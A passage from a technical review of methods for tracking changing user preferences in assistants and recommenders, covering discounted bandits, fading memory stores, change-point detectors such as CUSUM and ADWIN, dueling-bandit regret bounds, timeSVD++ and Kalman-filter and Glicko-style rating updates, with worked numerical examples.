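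Researchers study the problem as a bandit, a task in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. A common strategy, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's estimated payoff and picks the option with the highest total. Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines (2008) analyzed two versions of UCB for payoffs that change over time in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Discounted UCB calculates the estimate and the bonus by giving past rounds weights that shrink exponentially with age, and sliding-window UCB uses only recent rounds.

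In discounted UCB, an option's bonus is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its discounted count, which is the sum of the weights of the rounds in which the learner picked it. With γ = 0.9, 30 rounds without picking an option reduce its count by 96 percent and increase its bonus nearly fivefold, so the learner eventually tries it again. In the running example, the assistant would occasionally offer a short answer to someone who seems to want detail. Most of these trials would be unwelcome, but without them the assistant might never detect that her preference had changed.

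*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, by Yoan Russac, Claire Vernade and Olivier Cappé (2019), extends the approach to options that share features. Its algorithm, D-LinUCB, uses exponentially weighted past results to learn how much each feature contributes to the payoff. The result of a short answer about cooking can then inform its estimate for a short answer about travel. Son and colleagues describe their weighting as similar to this method.

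*PREFER* shows how the choice of what to display affects a system's ability to adapt when a user's preferences change. It represents a user's interests as shares of attention across about ten aspects of a product, such as color or skin feel, and selects review sentences for each summary to match those shares. It then compares the user's score for the summary with an average of the user's earlier scores, and raises the shares of the aspects in the summary if the new score is above this average or lowers them if it is below.

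In the simulation where the system's estimates lagged behind a user's shift from one aspect to another, the estimates moved to the new aspect when sentence selection included some randomness, but recovered less when the system always took the top-scoring sentences. This is probably because it kept selecting sentences about the old interest, so the scores contained little information about the new one.

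*PREFER* doesn't discount old scores, and its updates shrink with the square root of the number of rounds. This lets the estimate settle if the user's preferences are stable, but makes a late change harder to follow than an early one. Exponential weighting with a constant γ responds to a change in the thousandth round as fast as to one in the hundredth, but the noise in its estimate never falls below a fixed level.

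The paper also proves an upper bound on dynamic regret, which is the total extra loss a learner incurs compared with making the best choice at each moment. With a fixed initial step size, the bound on average regret per round shrinks to zero only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds. This condition again excludes a user whose preferences keep changing at a constant rate.

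### Memory entries that fade

Assistants that keep notes on their users often retrieve only a few of those notes for each question. Some systems give each note a strength that decays with a half-life, so older notes are less likely to be retrieved for the model.

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give each entry a strength v that decays with its age in days:

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λ · age^β), with λ = 0.1 · exp(−μ · importance)

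An entry's importance depends on how relevant it is to the recent conversation, how often the system has retrieved it, and how recent it is. Entries with high importance go into a long-term layer, where β is 0.8, and entries with low importance go into a short-term layer, where β is 1.2. At zero importance, the half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. Entries in the long-term layer have half-lives longer than 11.25 days because the system moves them out once their importance falls below 0.3. Each retrieval restores some of an entry's strength, and the system deletes entries that become too weak or go unused for too long.

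The curve imitates human forgetting, which the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured in the 19th century. But how fast people forget what they have learned is not evidence of how long their preferences last. Wei and colleagues describe the base rate of 0.1 as close to that of human short-term memory, but they chose it by trying different values on validation data, and it worked on their benchmarks.

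After 30 days of simulated conversation, the system retained 82.1 percent of critical facts, which include the user's preferences and constraints. Mem0, a memory system without fading, retained 78.4 percent. The system used 55 percent as much storage as Mem0 and was no less accurate overall, but it still lost more than one in six critical facts. The contribution of fading itself is unclear, because Wei and colleagues tested versions without the two layers, without the merging of related entries, and without the handling of contradictions, but none without fading.

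In *Fortunate Recall*, Mullick and Tüzün (2026) argue that different kinds of facts should fade at different rates. A language model sorts each fact into one of eleven categories, each with its own half-life. Facts about identity and relationships have a half-life of 19 days, health 12, hobbies 8, preferences and habits 6, and practical arrangements such as a flight time 4. When the assistant searches for relevant facts, it combines each fact's fading weight with how closely the fact matches the question.

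Mullick and Tüzün chose these figures to keep identity facts from crowding out other search results. The figures are not estimates of how long each kind of fact stays true, even though the decay term in the paper's model is the category's "survival function". In their first version, identity facts had a half-life of about 290 days and practical arrangements less than nine hours, which is arguably closer to how these things change. But identity facts then took 64 percent of the top five places in search results, whatever the question was. Narrowing the range of rates from a factor of 800 to a factor of 5.3 cut this share to about 30 percent. A system that judged relevance better could use a much longer half-life for identity facts than 19 days.

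The 6-day half-life for preferences also looks far too short compared with data from people. It removes 80 percent of a preference's weight in two weeks. In the HorizonBench survey, preferences changed at a rate of about 8 percent in two weeks. If that rate continued, half of them would have changed after roughly 116 days, and preferences not linked to an event are probably more stable than that.

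The paper's benchmark can't help correct such an error because changing the decay rates barely affects the results. It has 516 questions about 40 invented people, whose conversations span 18 simulated months. Mullick and Tüzün varied each category's half-life separately, from a quarter of its value to four times as much, and in ten of the eleven categories the system retrieved nearly the same entries. For preferences, any half-life from 1.5 to 24 days would work about equally well on this benchmark.

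The long time span helps explain this. After 12 weeks, a preference has less than a ten-thousandth of its original weight. The weights of outdated entries and their replacements typically differed by about 3 in 10 billion, so the ranking depended almost entirely on how closely each entry matched the question. Making a weight of nearly zero decay four times faster or slower changes very little.

In another test, Mullick and Tüzün removed the categories and the fading. They kept three simpler rules that mark an entry as replaced, expired or withdrawn, and otherwise ranked entries by how well they matched the question. The share of correct answers didn't change detectably, but the share of answers with invented or outdated claims rose from 12.0 to 24.2 percent because this version declined to answer less often than the full system. The two versions differed in several ways, so fading may still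 have contributed something, but most of the ability to give the current answer evidently came from rules that respond to what the user said.

### Why old facts can still be true

Discounting by age treats the time since a statement as evidence that the statement is no longer true. This is reasonable for some facts, but age alone can't show which ones. Mullick and Tüzün prove this with two cases. In both, one entry is 30 days old and another is one day old, and the older entry matches the question slightly better. The newer entry should rank first if it replaces the older one, as when a user who liked pizza now prefers sushi. The older entry should rank first if the two concern different things and both are still true. Because the ages and match scores are the same in both cases, any method that uses only these numbers must get one case wrong.

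The error is most dangerous for a fact that the user rarely mentions because it doesn't change. Suppose she says once that she is allergic to peanuts, and asks for dinner ideas 100 days later. With a half-life of 19 days, the allergy note retains less than 3 percent of its original weight. A note from yesterday that she enjoyed a Thai dish retains about 89 percent, even with the shorter half-life for preferences. If both notes match the question equally well and only one fits into the model's input, the model will receive the note about the Thai dish and not the one about the allergy.

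Retrieval can make the problem worse in FadeMem, because retrieving an entry strengthens it. Entries that come up every day stay strong, while one that matters twice a year keeps fading and becomes less likely to be retrieved when it matters. Nothing in the importance score measures how much harm a missing entry would cause.

Weighted comparisons are less vulnerable as long as feedback on the same question keeps arriving. If all of a user's choices between detailed and short answers lose weight together, their proportions stay the same, so the estimate doesn't change, although less evidence supports it. Memory entries are more vulnerable because they compete with newer entries on other subjects.

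Comparisons also lose this protection when the user stops making choices for a while and the system discounts by the day instead of by the choice. Suppose a user makes one choice a day, picks the detailed answer 80 percent of the time, and then stays away for a month. With γ = 0.9 per day, her past choices together weigh less than half as much as one new choice. If she first picks the short answer when she returns, her estimated preference for detail falls from 80 to 24 percent, even though that one choice could easily be noise.

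Many systems prevent such swings by pulling the estimate towards a default, usually the average user, when there is little evidence. This is sensible for a taste in answer length, since an average guess is unlikely to do much harm. It is risky for an allergy, because the default is that the user doesn't have one. These systems lack a separate record of how certain each estimate is. A method such as the Kalman filter keeps one, so an old estimate can become less certain without moving towards another value.

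For other facts, discounting by age has the wrong effect. A reminder of a flight in three weeks should gain weight as the flight approaches and lose it all after departure, but an age discount can only reduce weight. Mullick and Tüzün therefore tie such entries to the date of the event. Interests that return are a milder case. If a reader takes up motor racing again after six months, the system has to relearn her taste in it because discounting has erased nearly everything it had learned.

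The usual remedy is to exempt some facts from fading. When a question seems to concern a certain category, Mullick and Tüzün's system retrieves up to 20 entries from it, regardless of age. It also gives a minimum score to entries that contain amounts of money or other quantities, and exempts them from its rules for expired and replaced entries. With these protections, the system passed 94 percent of such questions, up from 81 percent. On questions about stable facts buried under months of conversation, the version built on a simple store of entries passed 97 percent, compared with 87 percent for Mem0. Old facts can thus survive in a system with half-lives of days, largely because other rules override the half-lives.

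Entries that are exempt from fading can still become outdated. A child may outgrow a milk allergy, and a vegetarian may start eating fish. The assistant will keep acting on such an entry until the user says something that contradicts it and the system recognizes that the new statement replaces the old one.

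## Detecting the point at which a preference changed

Discounting removes old feedback at a fixed rate, even when a user's preferences have been stable for years. The alternative is to keep all feedback until there is evidence of a change point, when the user's preferences switch from one stable setting to another. A change detector tests whether recent feedback still fits the model learned from older feedback, and raises an alarm when it doesn't. This approach suits sudden changes. Gradual drift has no single change point, so a detector may miss it for a long time or report it as several separate changes.

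### Adding up the evidence

E. S. Page published the classic test, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. It compares how well the old rate and a specified new rate explain the recent data.

Suppose a user picks the detailed answer 70 percent of the time, and the system is watching for a fall to 30 percent. A short choice is 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as probable after such a fall as before it, so it adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to a running sum. A detailed choice subtracts the same amount. In general, the sum after choice t is

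S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[P(choice t | new rate) / P(choice t | old rate)])

The system raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. With a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6, the choices since S was last zero must be at least 100 times as probable under the new rate as under the old one. In this example, they must include six more short choices than detailed ones.

The sum can't fall below zero, which keeps old evidence from delaying the response to a change. Without this floor, a year of detailed choices would push the sum far below zero, and the user would have to make about as many short choices to bring it back to zero.

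### How long detection takes

After the fall to 30 percent, 70 percent of choices add 0.85 nats (units of evidence measured with natural logarithms) and 30 percent subtract the same amount, so each choice adds 0.34 nats on average. Dividing the threshold of 4.6 by 0.34 gives a delay of about 14 choices. An exact calculation, which allows for the floor and the fixed size of each step, gives 13.

If the user's rate falls only to 50 percent, each choice adds about 0.087 nats of evidence even when the test is set for exactly that rate, so reaching the same threshold takes about 53 choices. Halving the size of the fall therefore makes detection take roughly four times as long.

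A lower threshold shortens the wait but causes more false alarms. For the fall from 70 to 30 percent, the averages are:

| Threshold | Choices needed to detect the fall | Choices until a false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| ln 10 | 6 | 44 |
| ln 100 | 13 | 690 |
| ln 1,000 | 21 | 8,900 |

Each higher threshold in the table adds about seven choices to the delay and makes false alarms more than ten times rarer. Simpler rules offer a worse trade-off. For this user, waiting for five short choices in a row would take 16 or 17 choices on average after the fall and would give a false alarm about every 590 choices. CUSUM with a threshold of ln 100 is both faster and more reliable.

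These figures assume the system knows the old rate. An estimate from 20 choices is typically off by about ten percentage points. If the user's real rate was 60 percent and the system estimated it at 70, false alarms would occur about once every 126 choices instead of once every 690.

The delay is a serious problem for users who give little feedback. If a user compares two answers once a day, the system would take about two weeks to detect a complete reversal in her preference, and nearly two months to detect that she had become indifferent. At one comparison a week, it would take about three months and a year. If preferences kept changing at the rate in the HorizonBench survey, many would change again before the system had detected the first change. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms, which add up across users. With a threshold of ln 100 and a million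 users who each make one choice a day, a provider would get about 1,500 false alarms daily.

### A window that changes length

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that works without the old and new rates that CUSUM needs. ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations that grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they don't, so the developer doesn't have to guess how fast preferences change.

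After each new observation, ADWIN considers the possible ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest data and checks again. For an older part with n₀ observations and a newer part with n₁, where every observation is between 0 and 1, the threshold is

ε = √[ ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) ]

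Here δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. The threshold is high when either part is small, because a small sample can have an unusual average by chance. The logarithm accounts for the many splits the method tests. Bifet and Gavaldà also developed a version, ADWIN2, that uses less time and memory.

ADWIN's flexibility makes it slow to detect changes with the amount of data one person supplies. Suppose the window holds 100 choices at a 70 percent rate, the rate falls to 30 percent, and δ is 0.05. The difference between the averages typically passes the threshold after about 42 new choices, compared with 13 for CUSUM. If the rate falls to 50 percent instead, ADWIN may never detect the change, because with only 100 old choices the threshold stays above 25 percentage points however many new choices arrive, and the difference is 20 points. Even with 1,000 old choices, detecting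 this change would take nearly 170 new ones.

ADWIN also misses changes that leave the average the same. A user who once picked detailed answers half the time, at random, may now pick them for every question about money and no others. If half her questions are about money, her overall rate is still 50 percent.

The limit on false alarms applies to each step, so they can still accumulate over a long history. The limit also assumes that observations are independent, which a user's successive choices often aren't. Tosi and Theobald report in *OPTWIN* that state-of-the-art drift detectors still have high false-positive rates.

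### Estimating how long a preference has lasted

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that calculates a probability for every possible time since the last change, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. The paper calls this time the run length, r. If r is 12, the last 12 choices reflect the user's current preference and the choices before them reflect an earlier one.

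The method needs a hazard rate H, the chance that a change occurs at any given step. This chance can depend on how long it has been since the last change. *BLAST* (2025), which adapts the method to streams of images, recommends setting the hazard from prior knowledge and treats a constant rate as a natural choice when no such knowledge is available. If a preference has an 8 percent chance of changing in any two-week period and the user makes one choice a day, H is about 1 in 170.

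Each new choice x_t leads to four steps:

1. For every possible run length, calculate how probable x_t was, given only the choices in that run.
2. Multiply the run's previous probability by this figure and by 1 − H. This is the weight for the run continuing, so its length grows by one.
3. Multiply the same previous probability and figure by H instead, and add up the results for all runs. This is the weight for a change, which sets the run length to zero.
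4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they sum to 1.

With a constant hazard H, the probability that the run length r is zero always equals H, however surprising the latest choice was. Evidence of a change appears only with later choices, when short runs predict them better than long ones do.

Suppose a user has picked the detailed answer in 70 of 100 choices, and the system assumes that her preference has not changed so far. The hazard, which is the probability of a change at each choice, is 1 in 100. After a change, the system treats all rates of picking detailed answers, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. If she now picks only short answers, the probability that her preference has changed rises to about 12 percent after three choices, 46 percent after five and 84 percent after seven. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, seven short choices would raise it to only about 35 percent.

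The system can then predict her next choice by averaging the predictions of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities. After the seven short choices, the predicted chance of a detailed choice is about 20 percent with H at 1 in 100. A model that weighted all 107 choices equally would still give about 65 percent. The prediction changes with each new choice, so the system doesn't use a single threshold to decide when to abandon the old model.

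The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, which steadily slows the calculation. Adams and MacKay therefore suggest dropping the least likely ones once their total probability is below a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on stock market returns, the dates of mining disasters and measurements from a well, where the estimated run length dropped to zero at abrupt shifts in the readings. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the same calculation to a bandit whose payoffs switch at unknown times.

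The method assumes that the preference after a change is unrelated to the one before. This is often wrong for people. When a user returns to detailed answers after a month of short ones, the method starts a new run from nothing, even though the system has extensive evidence about her earlier preference for detail.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is a restart, in which the system deletes the old user model and learns a new one from later feedback. If the alarm was false, the system has deleted an accurate model. Even after a real change, it has to serve the user without an accurate model until it has collected enough new feedback.

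A warm start avoids some of this loss by building the new model from the recent feedback that triggered the alarm. But this feedback is a biased sample. In the CUSUM example, the choices since the sum was last zero always include six more short ones than detailed ones, whether or not the user's preference has changed. If there are ten such choices, eight are short. A new model fitted only to them will at first favor short answers even after a false alarm, and will tend to exaggerate the change after a real one.

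The third option is to keep the old model and return to it if it predicts the user's choices well again. Wu, Iyer and Wang (2018), in *Learning Contextual Bandits in a Non-stationary Environment*, use a partial version of this idea. Their algorithm, dLinUCB, maintains several models, each of which predicts a user's response from the features of an item, such as a news article. Each prediction comes with an error margin. The algorithm calculates the share of recent predictions that missed by more than this margin, and discards a model if the share is too high:

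share of misses > δ₁ + √[ ln(1/δ₂) / (2τ) ]

Here δ₁ is the highest miss rate expected when nothing has changed, τ is the number of recent predictions, and δ₂ is the maximum chance of discarding a model that is still accurate. With τ = 200 and both δ₁ and δ₂ at 5 percent, the algorithm discards a model that misses more than about 14 percent of those predictions.

The algorithm can use a lower miss-rate threshold for creating a new model than for discarding an old one. The old and new models then run side by side for a while, and the algorithm follows the one with the best recent record, with some allowance for uncertainty. This gives an old model a chance to recover after a false alarm. But the algorithm can't go back to a discarded model if the preference returns months later.

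### Tests on clicks and music

Wu and colleagues simulated 5,000 recommendations in which preferences changed every 800. The dynamic regret, or total reward lost compared with the best choice each time, was 66 for dLinUCB, 250 for an earlier algorithm that detected changes more slowly, and 386 for LinUCB, a standard algorithm that assumes preferences don't change. In a version with less noise, halving the time between changes to 400 recommendations raised dLinUCB's regret from 54 to 112, because it had to detect twice as many changes and learn the new preferences after each one.

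The researchers also used records of 45.8 million visits to a Yahoo news page over ten days in 2009. With one set of models shared by all users, dLinUCB got about 50 percent more clicks than LinUCB. But dLinUCB's models turned out to correspond to different groups of users, so some of the gain came from personalization rather than from detecting changes. The gain was about 15 percent over a version of LinUCB that already had separate models for groups of users. The data had no user identities, so the experiment couldn't test whether the algorithm tracked changes in any one person.

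For a test with known change points, Wu and colleagues joined the histories of different people into one artificial user, so the preferences changed where one history ended and the next began. On data from the music service Last.fm, dLinUCB found almost all the changes between groups of users and did nearly as well as an algorithm that was given the change points. On the bookmarking site Delicious, where feedback was sparser, it made more early and late detections, and at first did worse than LinUCB. Replacing one person with another is probably a larger change than most people go through, so real changes would be harder to detect.

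*Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2020) presents PSLinUCB, an algorithm that allows preferences for different items to change at different times. For example, a child may take up sports, lose interest in toys some years later, and like the same snacks throughout. For each item, the algorithm keeps a window of recent responses and tests whether a model learned from earlier responses predicts the recent ones correctly on average. If the average error passes a threshold, the algorithm restarts the model for that item only, using the responses in the window as its starting data. Restarting the whole user model would also delete what it had learned about the snacks.

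On a tenth of the Yahoo data, PSLinUCB raised the share of recommended articles that people clicked from 5.49 to 5.64 percent in one version and from 5.64 to 5.71 percent in another, relative gains of 2.7 and 1.3 percent over the same algorithms without change detection. On Last.fm, the gains were 2 and 2.4 percent. This comparison isolates the effect of detection better than Wu and colleagues' 50 percent figure, and it suggests that the effect is modest.

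PSLinUCB also needed a lot of feedback. Its windows held 1,000 or 1,200 responses to each item, pooled from many users. In the first Yahoo version, the alarm threshold was 2.5 percentage points, nearly half the average click rate, so the system would usually miss smaller shifts. No single reader responds to an article 1,000 times, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the data on any one user are limited. Their results show that a recommender can detect changes in an item's appeal to its audience, which is much easier than detecting changes in one person's preferences.

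The algorithm's mathematical guarantee applies to a modified version that, like discounted UCB, keeps trying every item.

### Measuring regret when preferences change

Most of these algorithms learn from ratings or clicks on one item at a time. Researchers study feedback from comparisons as a dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly offers two of K options and sees only which one the user picks. The usual measure of success is again dynamic regret. If a_t and b_t are the options offered at time t, and best_t is the option that beats every other one more than half the time, dynamic regret over T comparisons is

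regret = Σ_t ½ · [ (P_t(best_t beats a_t) − ½) + (P_t(best_t beats b_t) − ½) ]

If a user picks the detailed answer over the short one 70 percent of the time, offering one of each adds 0.1 to the regret, and offering two short answers adds 0.2. Offering two detailed answers adds no regret, but her choice between them doesn't show which kind she prefers.

The older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the best single option for the whole period. It can be zero even if the learner never adapts. Suppose a user prefers detailed answers for the first half of the period and short ones, just as strongly, for the second half. A system that always offers detailed answers has no static regret, because no fixed choice would have done better, but its dynamic regret grows throughout the second half.

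*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) relates dynamic regret to two measures of change. The number of switches, S, is how many times any choice probability changes. The total variation, V, is the sum of the largest change at each step. If the probability that a user chooses one option over another falls from 70 to 30 percent in one step, S is 1 and V is 0.4. If the same fall takes 100 small steps, S is 100 but V is still 0.4, so total variation is the better measure for gradual drift.

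Their algorithm keeps regret below about √(SKT) or (VK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. After each comparison, the algorithm gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option that has been losing can recover quickly once the user starts to prefer it. It does this without trying to detect changes.

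The developer must know S or V in advance to achieve the better limits, which is unrealistic for a new user. If S is unknown, the first limit grows to S·√(KT), which is three times as large when S is 9. Like the guarantees for NS-DPO and *PREFER*, neither limit is much use if preferences keep changing at a constant rate.

### Counting only the changes that matter

The number of switches includes many changes that shouldn't affect what the system offers. Suppose a user always prefers plain paragraphs but keeps changing her mind about whether tables are better than bullet points. A system that restarted at every switch would repeatedly discard the evidence that she prefers paragraphs. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) gives an example in which the best option always wins 55 percent of the time while two worse ones trade places at every step, so the number of switches grows with every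 comparison even though the best option never changes.

One algorithm's regret depends only on how many times the best option changes, which the developer doesn't need to know. The algorithm keeps a set of good options and eliminates one when another has beaten it by a large enough total over some period. It also retries eliminated options at random times, since one of them may have become the best. It restarts when no good options are left, which with high probability happens only if the best option has changed.

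Some changes in the best option don't matter much either. If short answers overtake detailed ones by a tiny margin for a day, a system that ignores this loses almost nothing. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore say that a significant change has occurred once every option has had significant regret over some period since the last significant change, so no option would have been safe to keep offering. An option has significant regret over a period of n comparisons if offering it throughout would have led to a total regret of at least √(Kn).

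With two options, choosing the one that loses to the best 70 to 30 adds a loss of 0.2 per comparison, and the accumulated loss reaches this level after about 50 comparisons. If it loses only 55 to 45, this takes about 800. A smaller loss has to last much longer to reach the level, similar to how a smaller change takes longer to detect.

### When tracking is impossible

Ideally, regret would depend only on the number of significant changes. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proves that no algorithm can achieve this for all preferences that have a best option at each moment. In the proof, regret over T rounds can be at least T/8 even though no significant change occurs.

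The proof uses three options, such as long, medium and short answers. Before each comparison, a coin toss decides the user's mood. In one mood, she slightly prefers long to medium and medium to short, but always picks long over short. In the other, she has the opposite preferences. Medium answers are safe because they are never much worse than the best option. Long and short answers are each much worse than the best option half the time.

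The system can't discover this, because it doesn't observe the mood. Every comparison comes out 50–50 when averaged over the coin tosses, so the three options look identical. Always offering medium answers would work for this user but fail for one whose safe option was long answers, and the feedback from the two users would look the same.

Two further assumptions rule out such cases. Both concern the strength of a preference, which is the probability of picking the preferred option minus one half. If a user prefers a to b and b to c, strong stochastic transitivity requires her preference for a over c to be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two. The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no stronger than their sum. The mood example violates the second assumption because it combines two slight preferences with a certain one. Suk and Agarwal show that a similar example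 defeats any algorithm when only the second assumption holds. When both hold at every moment, their algorithm achieves a regret of about √(KLT), where L is the number of significant changes, without knowing L in advance.

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both assumptions, because it gives each option a single score and the logistic curve flattens as the difference between scores grows. But a user's preferences may violate these assumptions even when the model is fitted to her choices. If her choices depend on a mood or situation that the system can't observe, the model may score the three lengths equally. Recording the situation, such as whether she is at work, could reveal a pattern that averaging across situations hides.

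Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is of little use for one person's feedback. The full limit on regret includes the cube of the logarithm of T, the number of comparisons. For 1,000 comparisons, that cube is about 330. With two options and no significant changes, the limit would then exceed the largest possible regret unless an unspecified constant in the theorem were below about 0.03.

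## User models with time built in

Discounting and change detection both reduce the influence of old feedback. A system can instead keep all the feedback and model how preferences change, so that a rating from three years ago counts as evidence of what the user liked then.

### Splitting a rating into dated parts

An influential early model of this kind is timeSVD++, which Koren introduced in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009). He tested it on more than 100 million dated film ratings that about 480,000 Netflix customers gave between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In slightly simplified form, it predicts user u's rating of film i on day t as

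rating = μ + b_i(t) + b_u(t) + q_i · p_u(t)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_i(t) is how far above or below average people rate the film at that time, and b_u(t) is how generous or harsh the user is. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more, and Joe gives 0.3 less than most people, so the prediction before considering his taste is 3.9. In the last term, which adds the user's taste, the vector q_i describes the film on dimensions such as comedy or action, and p_u(t) describes how much the user likes each of them.

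The film's bias b_i(t) has a separate value for each period of about ten weeks. People can change from one day to the next, and they supply much less data, on average 208 ratings spread over about 40 days. Koren therefore built the user's bias from three parts:

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u · dev_u(t) + b_(u,t)

The first part is a stable level. The second is a gradual drift, where dev_u(t) grows with the distance between day t and the user's average rating date, and α_u sets the drift's direction and speed. The third is a separate correction for each day the user rated something. Each dimension of the user's taste has the same three parts.

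In a later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren explains that the daily corrections help prediction by cleaning the data, even though the model has none for future days and sets them to zero. If someone gives unusually high ratings one evening, that day's correction absorbs the effect of the good mood, so the mood has less influence on the estimate of the stable level. The correction can also absorb the effect of ratings from another family member who used the account that day. A model with a fast and a slow component can represent a state that lasts two weeks better than daily corrections can.

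Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical prediction error in stars that gives extra weight to large misses. He first left out taste and added the time effects one by one:

| Model without taste | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.9799 |
| Film bias changes | 0.9771 |
| User bias also drifts gradually | 0.9731 |
| User bias also has daily corrections | 0.9605 |

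When the model included taste, represented in 200 dimensions, its RMSE was 0.8911 without time effects and 0.8799 with them. For comparison, Netflix's own system scored 0.9514, and the team that won the company's million-dollar contest reached 0.8554 with the help of Koren's methods.

In this simple model, the daily corrections, which capture day-to-day fluctuation, account for nearly two thirds of the improvement in the table, and gradual drift in user bias accounts for about a fifth. A change in user bias raises or lowers all of that user's predicted ratings equally, so by itself it can't change which film the system recommends. Koren doesn't report how much of the full model's improvement came from letting taste change, so the results don't show how far people's tastes drifted, as opposed to their use of the star scale.

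### What old ratings are still good for

Koren also tried exponential discounting at various rates. Predictions improved as he weakened the discount and were best with none, even though users' tastes and rating habits changed.

One reason is that many old preferences persisted. Another is that an old rating contains information about the films as well as the user. If she gave two war films five stars in the same week of 2001, that suggests the films appeal to the same people, even if she no longer watches war films. Koren's second model uses this distinction. When it predicts a rating, the influence of the user's earlier ratings fades at a rate learned for that user. But when it learns which films are related, errors on old and new ratings count equally. Adding these time effects lowered the RMSE of this kind of model from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

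This argument against discounting is much weaker for an assistant that learns a single number, such as a preference for long answers, from one person's choices, because an old choice then provides no information about anything else. Whether discounting helps also depends on how much preferences change. It helped in Son and colleagues' experiments, where the preferences behind the data shifted or reversed for everyone at once.

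timeSVD++ is better at explaining the past than at following the present. Koren made no attempt to predict future changes, and on a user's most recent day the model has little basis for distinguishing a new taste from a mood.

### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, updates an estimate with each new reading and tracks how uncertain the estimate is. The simplest version assumes that the preference takes a small random step each day and that each reading equals the preference plus random noise. It needs four numbers: the current estimate m, the variance P of its error, the variance R of the noise in a reading, and the variance q that drift adds per day.

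1. When a reading arrives after Δ days, leave m unchanged and increase its variance to P′ = P + q·Δ.
2. Calculate the surprise, which is the reading y minus the estimate m.
3. Move the estimate by a fraction K of the surprise, so that the new estimate is m + K·(y − m).
4. Reduce the variance to (1 − K)·P′, because the reading has added information.

The fraction K is called the gain. After the move, the error consists of a share 1 − K of the old error and a share K of the reading's noise. If these are independent, the variance of the new error is (1 − K)²·P′ + K²·R. This is smallest when

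K = P′ / (P′ + R)

Substituting this K into the expression gives the variance in step 4. With this K, the estimate moves a lot when it is more uncertain than the reading, and only a little when the reading is noisier.

Suppose a user rates long answers from 0 to 10. The system's estimate is 7, with a variance of 0.5. The noise variance is 4, so a rating is typically off by two points, and drift adds a variance of 0.1 per day. The user now gives a long answer a 3:

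| | Rating comes the next day | Rating comes after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before the rating | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| Gain | 0.6 / 4.6 = 13% | 6.5 / 10.5 = 62% |
| New estimate | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Variance after the rating | 0.52 | 2.5 |

The estimate stays at 7 throughout the 60 days of silence, but it becomes less certain, with the typical error rising from 0.7 to 2.5 points. If the user returns and asks a question, the system has good reason to check whether she still likes long answers as much as before, even though it has no evidence that she likes them less.

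### How the filter becomes exponential weighting

If the user gives one rating a day, drift keeps adding variance and the ratings keep removing it. The two soon balance. In the example, the gain settles at 14.6 percent, and each update becomes

new estimate = 0.854 · old estimate + 0.146 · y

This is exponential weighting with a discount factor γ of 0.854. More generally, the filter's long-run discount factor satisfies

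q / R = (1 − γ)² / γ

where q is now the drift variance between one reading and the next. A γ of 0.9 is right when this variance is 1/90 of the noise variance, and a γ of 0.99 when it is 1/9,900. Choosing a discount factor thus amounts to assuming a ratio of drift to noise.

The two methods differ when readings are irregular. After 60 days without a rating, exponential weighting with γ = 0.854 would move the estimate by 14.6 percent of the surprise if it discounted by the reading, as if no time had passed. If it discounted by the day, it would move the estimate by 99.9 percent of the surprise and discard almost all of the old estimate. The filter moves it by 62 percent, a compromise between an old estimate that may be out of date and a noisy new rating.

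Someone still has to choose q and R. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) recommends the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. As with the discount factor, this may take more data than one user provides.

### Ratings for chess players and for answers

The Glicko system, which the statistician Mark Glickman invented in the mid-1990s to rate chess players, applies the same idea to pairwise results. As Glickman explains in *GLICKO-BOOST*, each player has a rating and a "ratings deviation", which measures how uncertain the rating is. The deviation grows while a player is inactive, and a player with a large deviation typically gains or loses many points after a game.

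A personalized assistant can use a rating system such as Glicko by treating the detailed and the short answer as players and each choice the user makes as a game. Duffield and colleagues describe Glicko as closely related to a Kalman filter for a Bradley-Terry model in which the scores drift. Without drift, the model is stationary and its uncertainty shrinks towards zero as results accumulate, which they consider unrealistic in many practical settings.

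If m is the estimated lead of the detailed answer, P′ its variance just before a choice, and p = σ(m) the predicted chance that the user picks the detailed answer, the filter's approximate update is

new m = m + [P′ / (1 + P′·p·(1 − p))] · (y − p)

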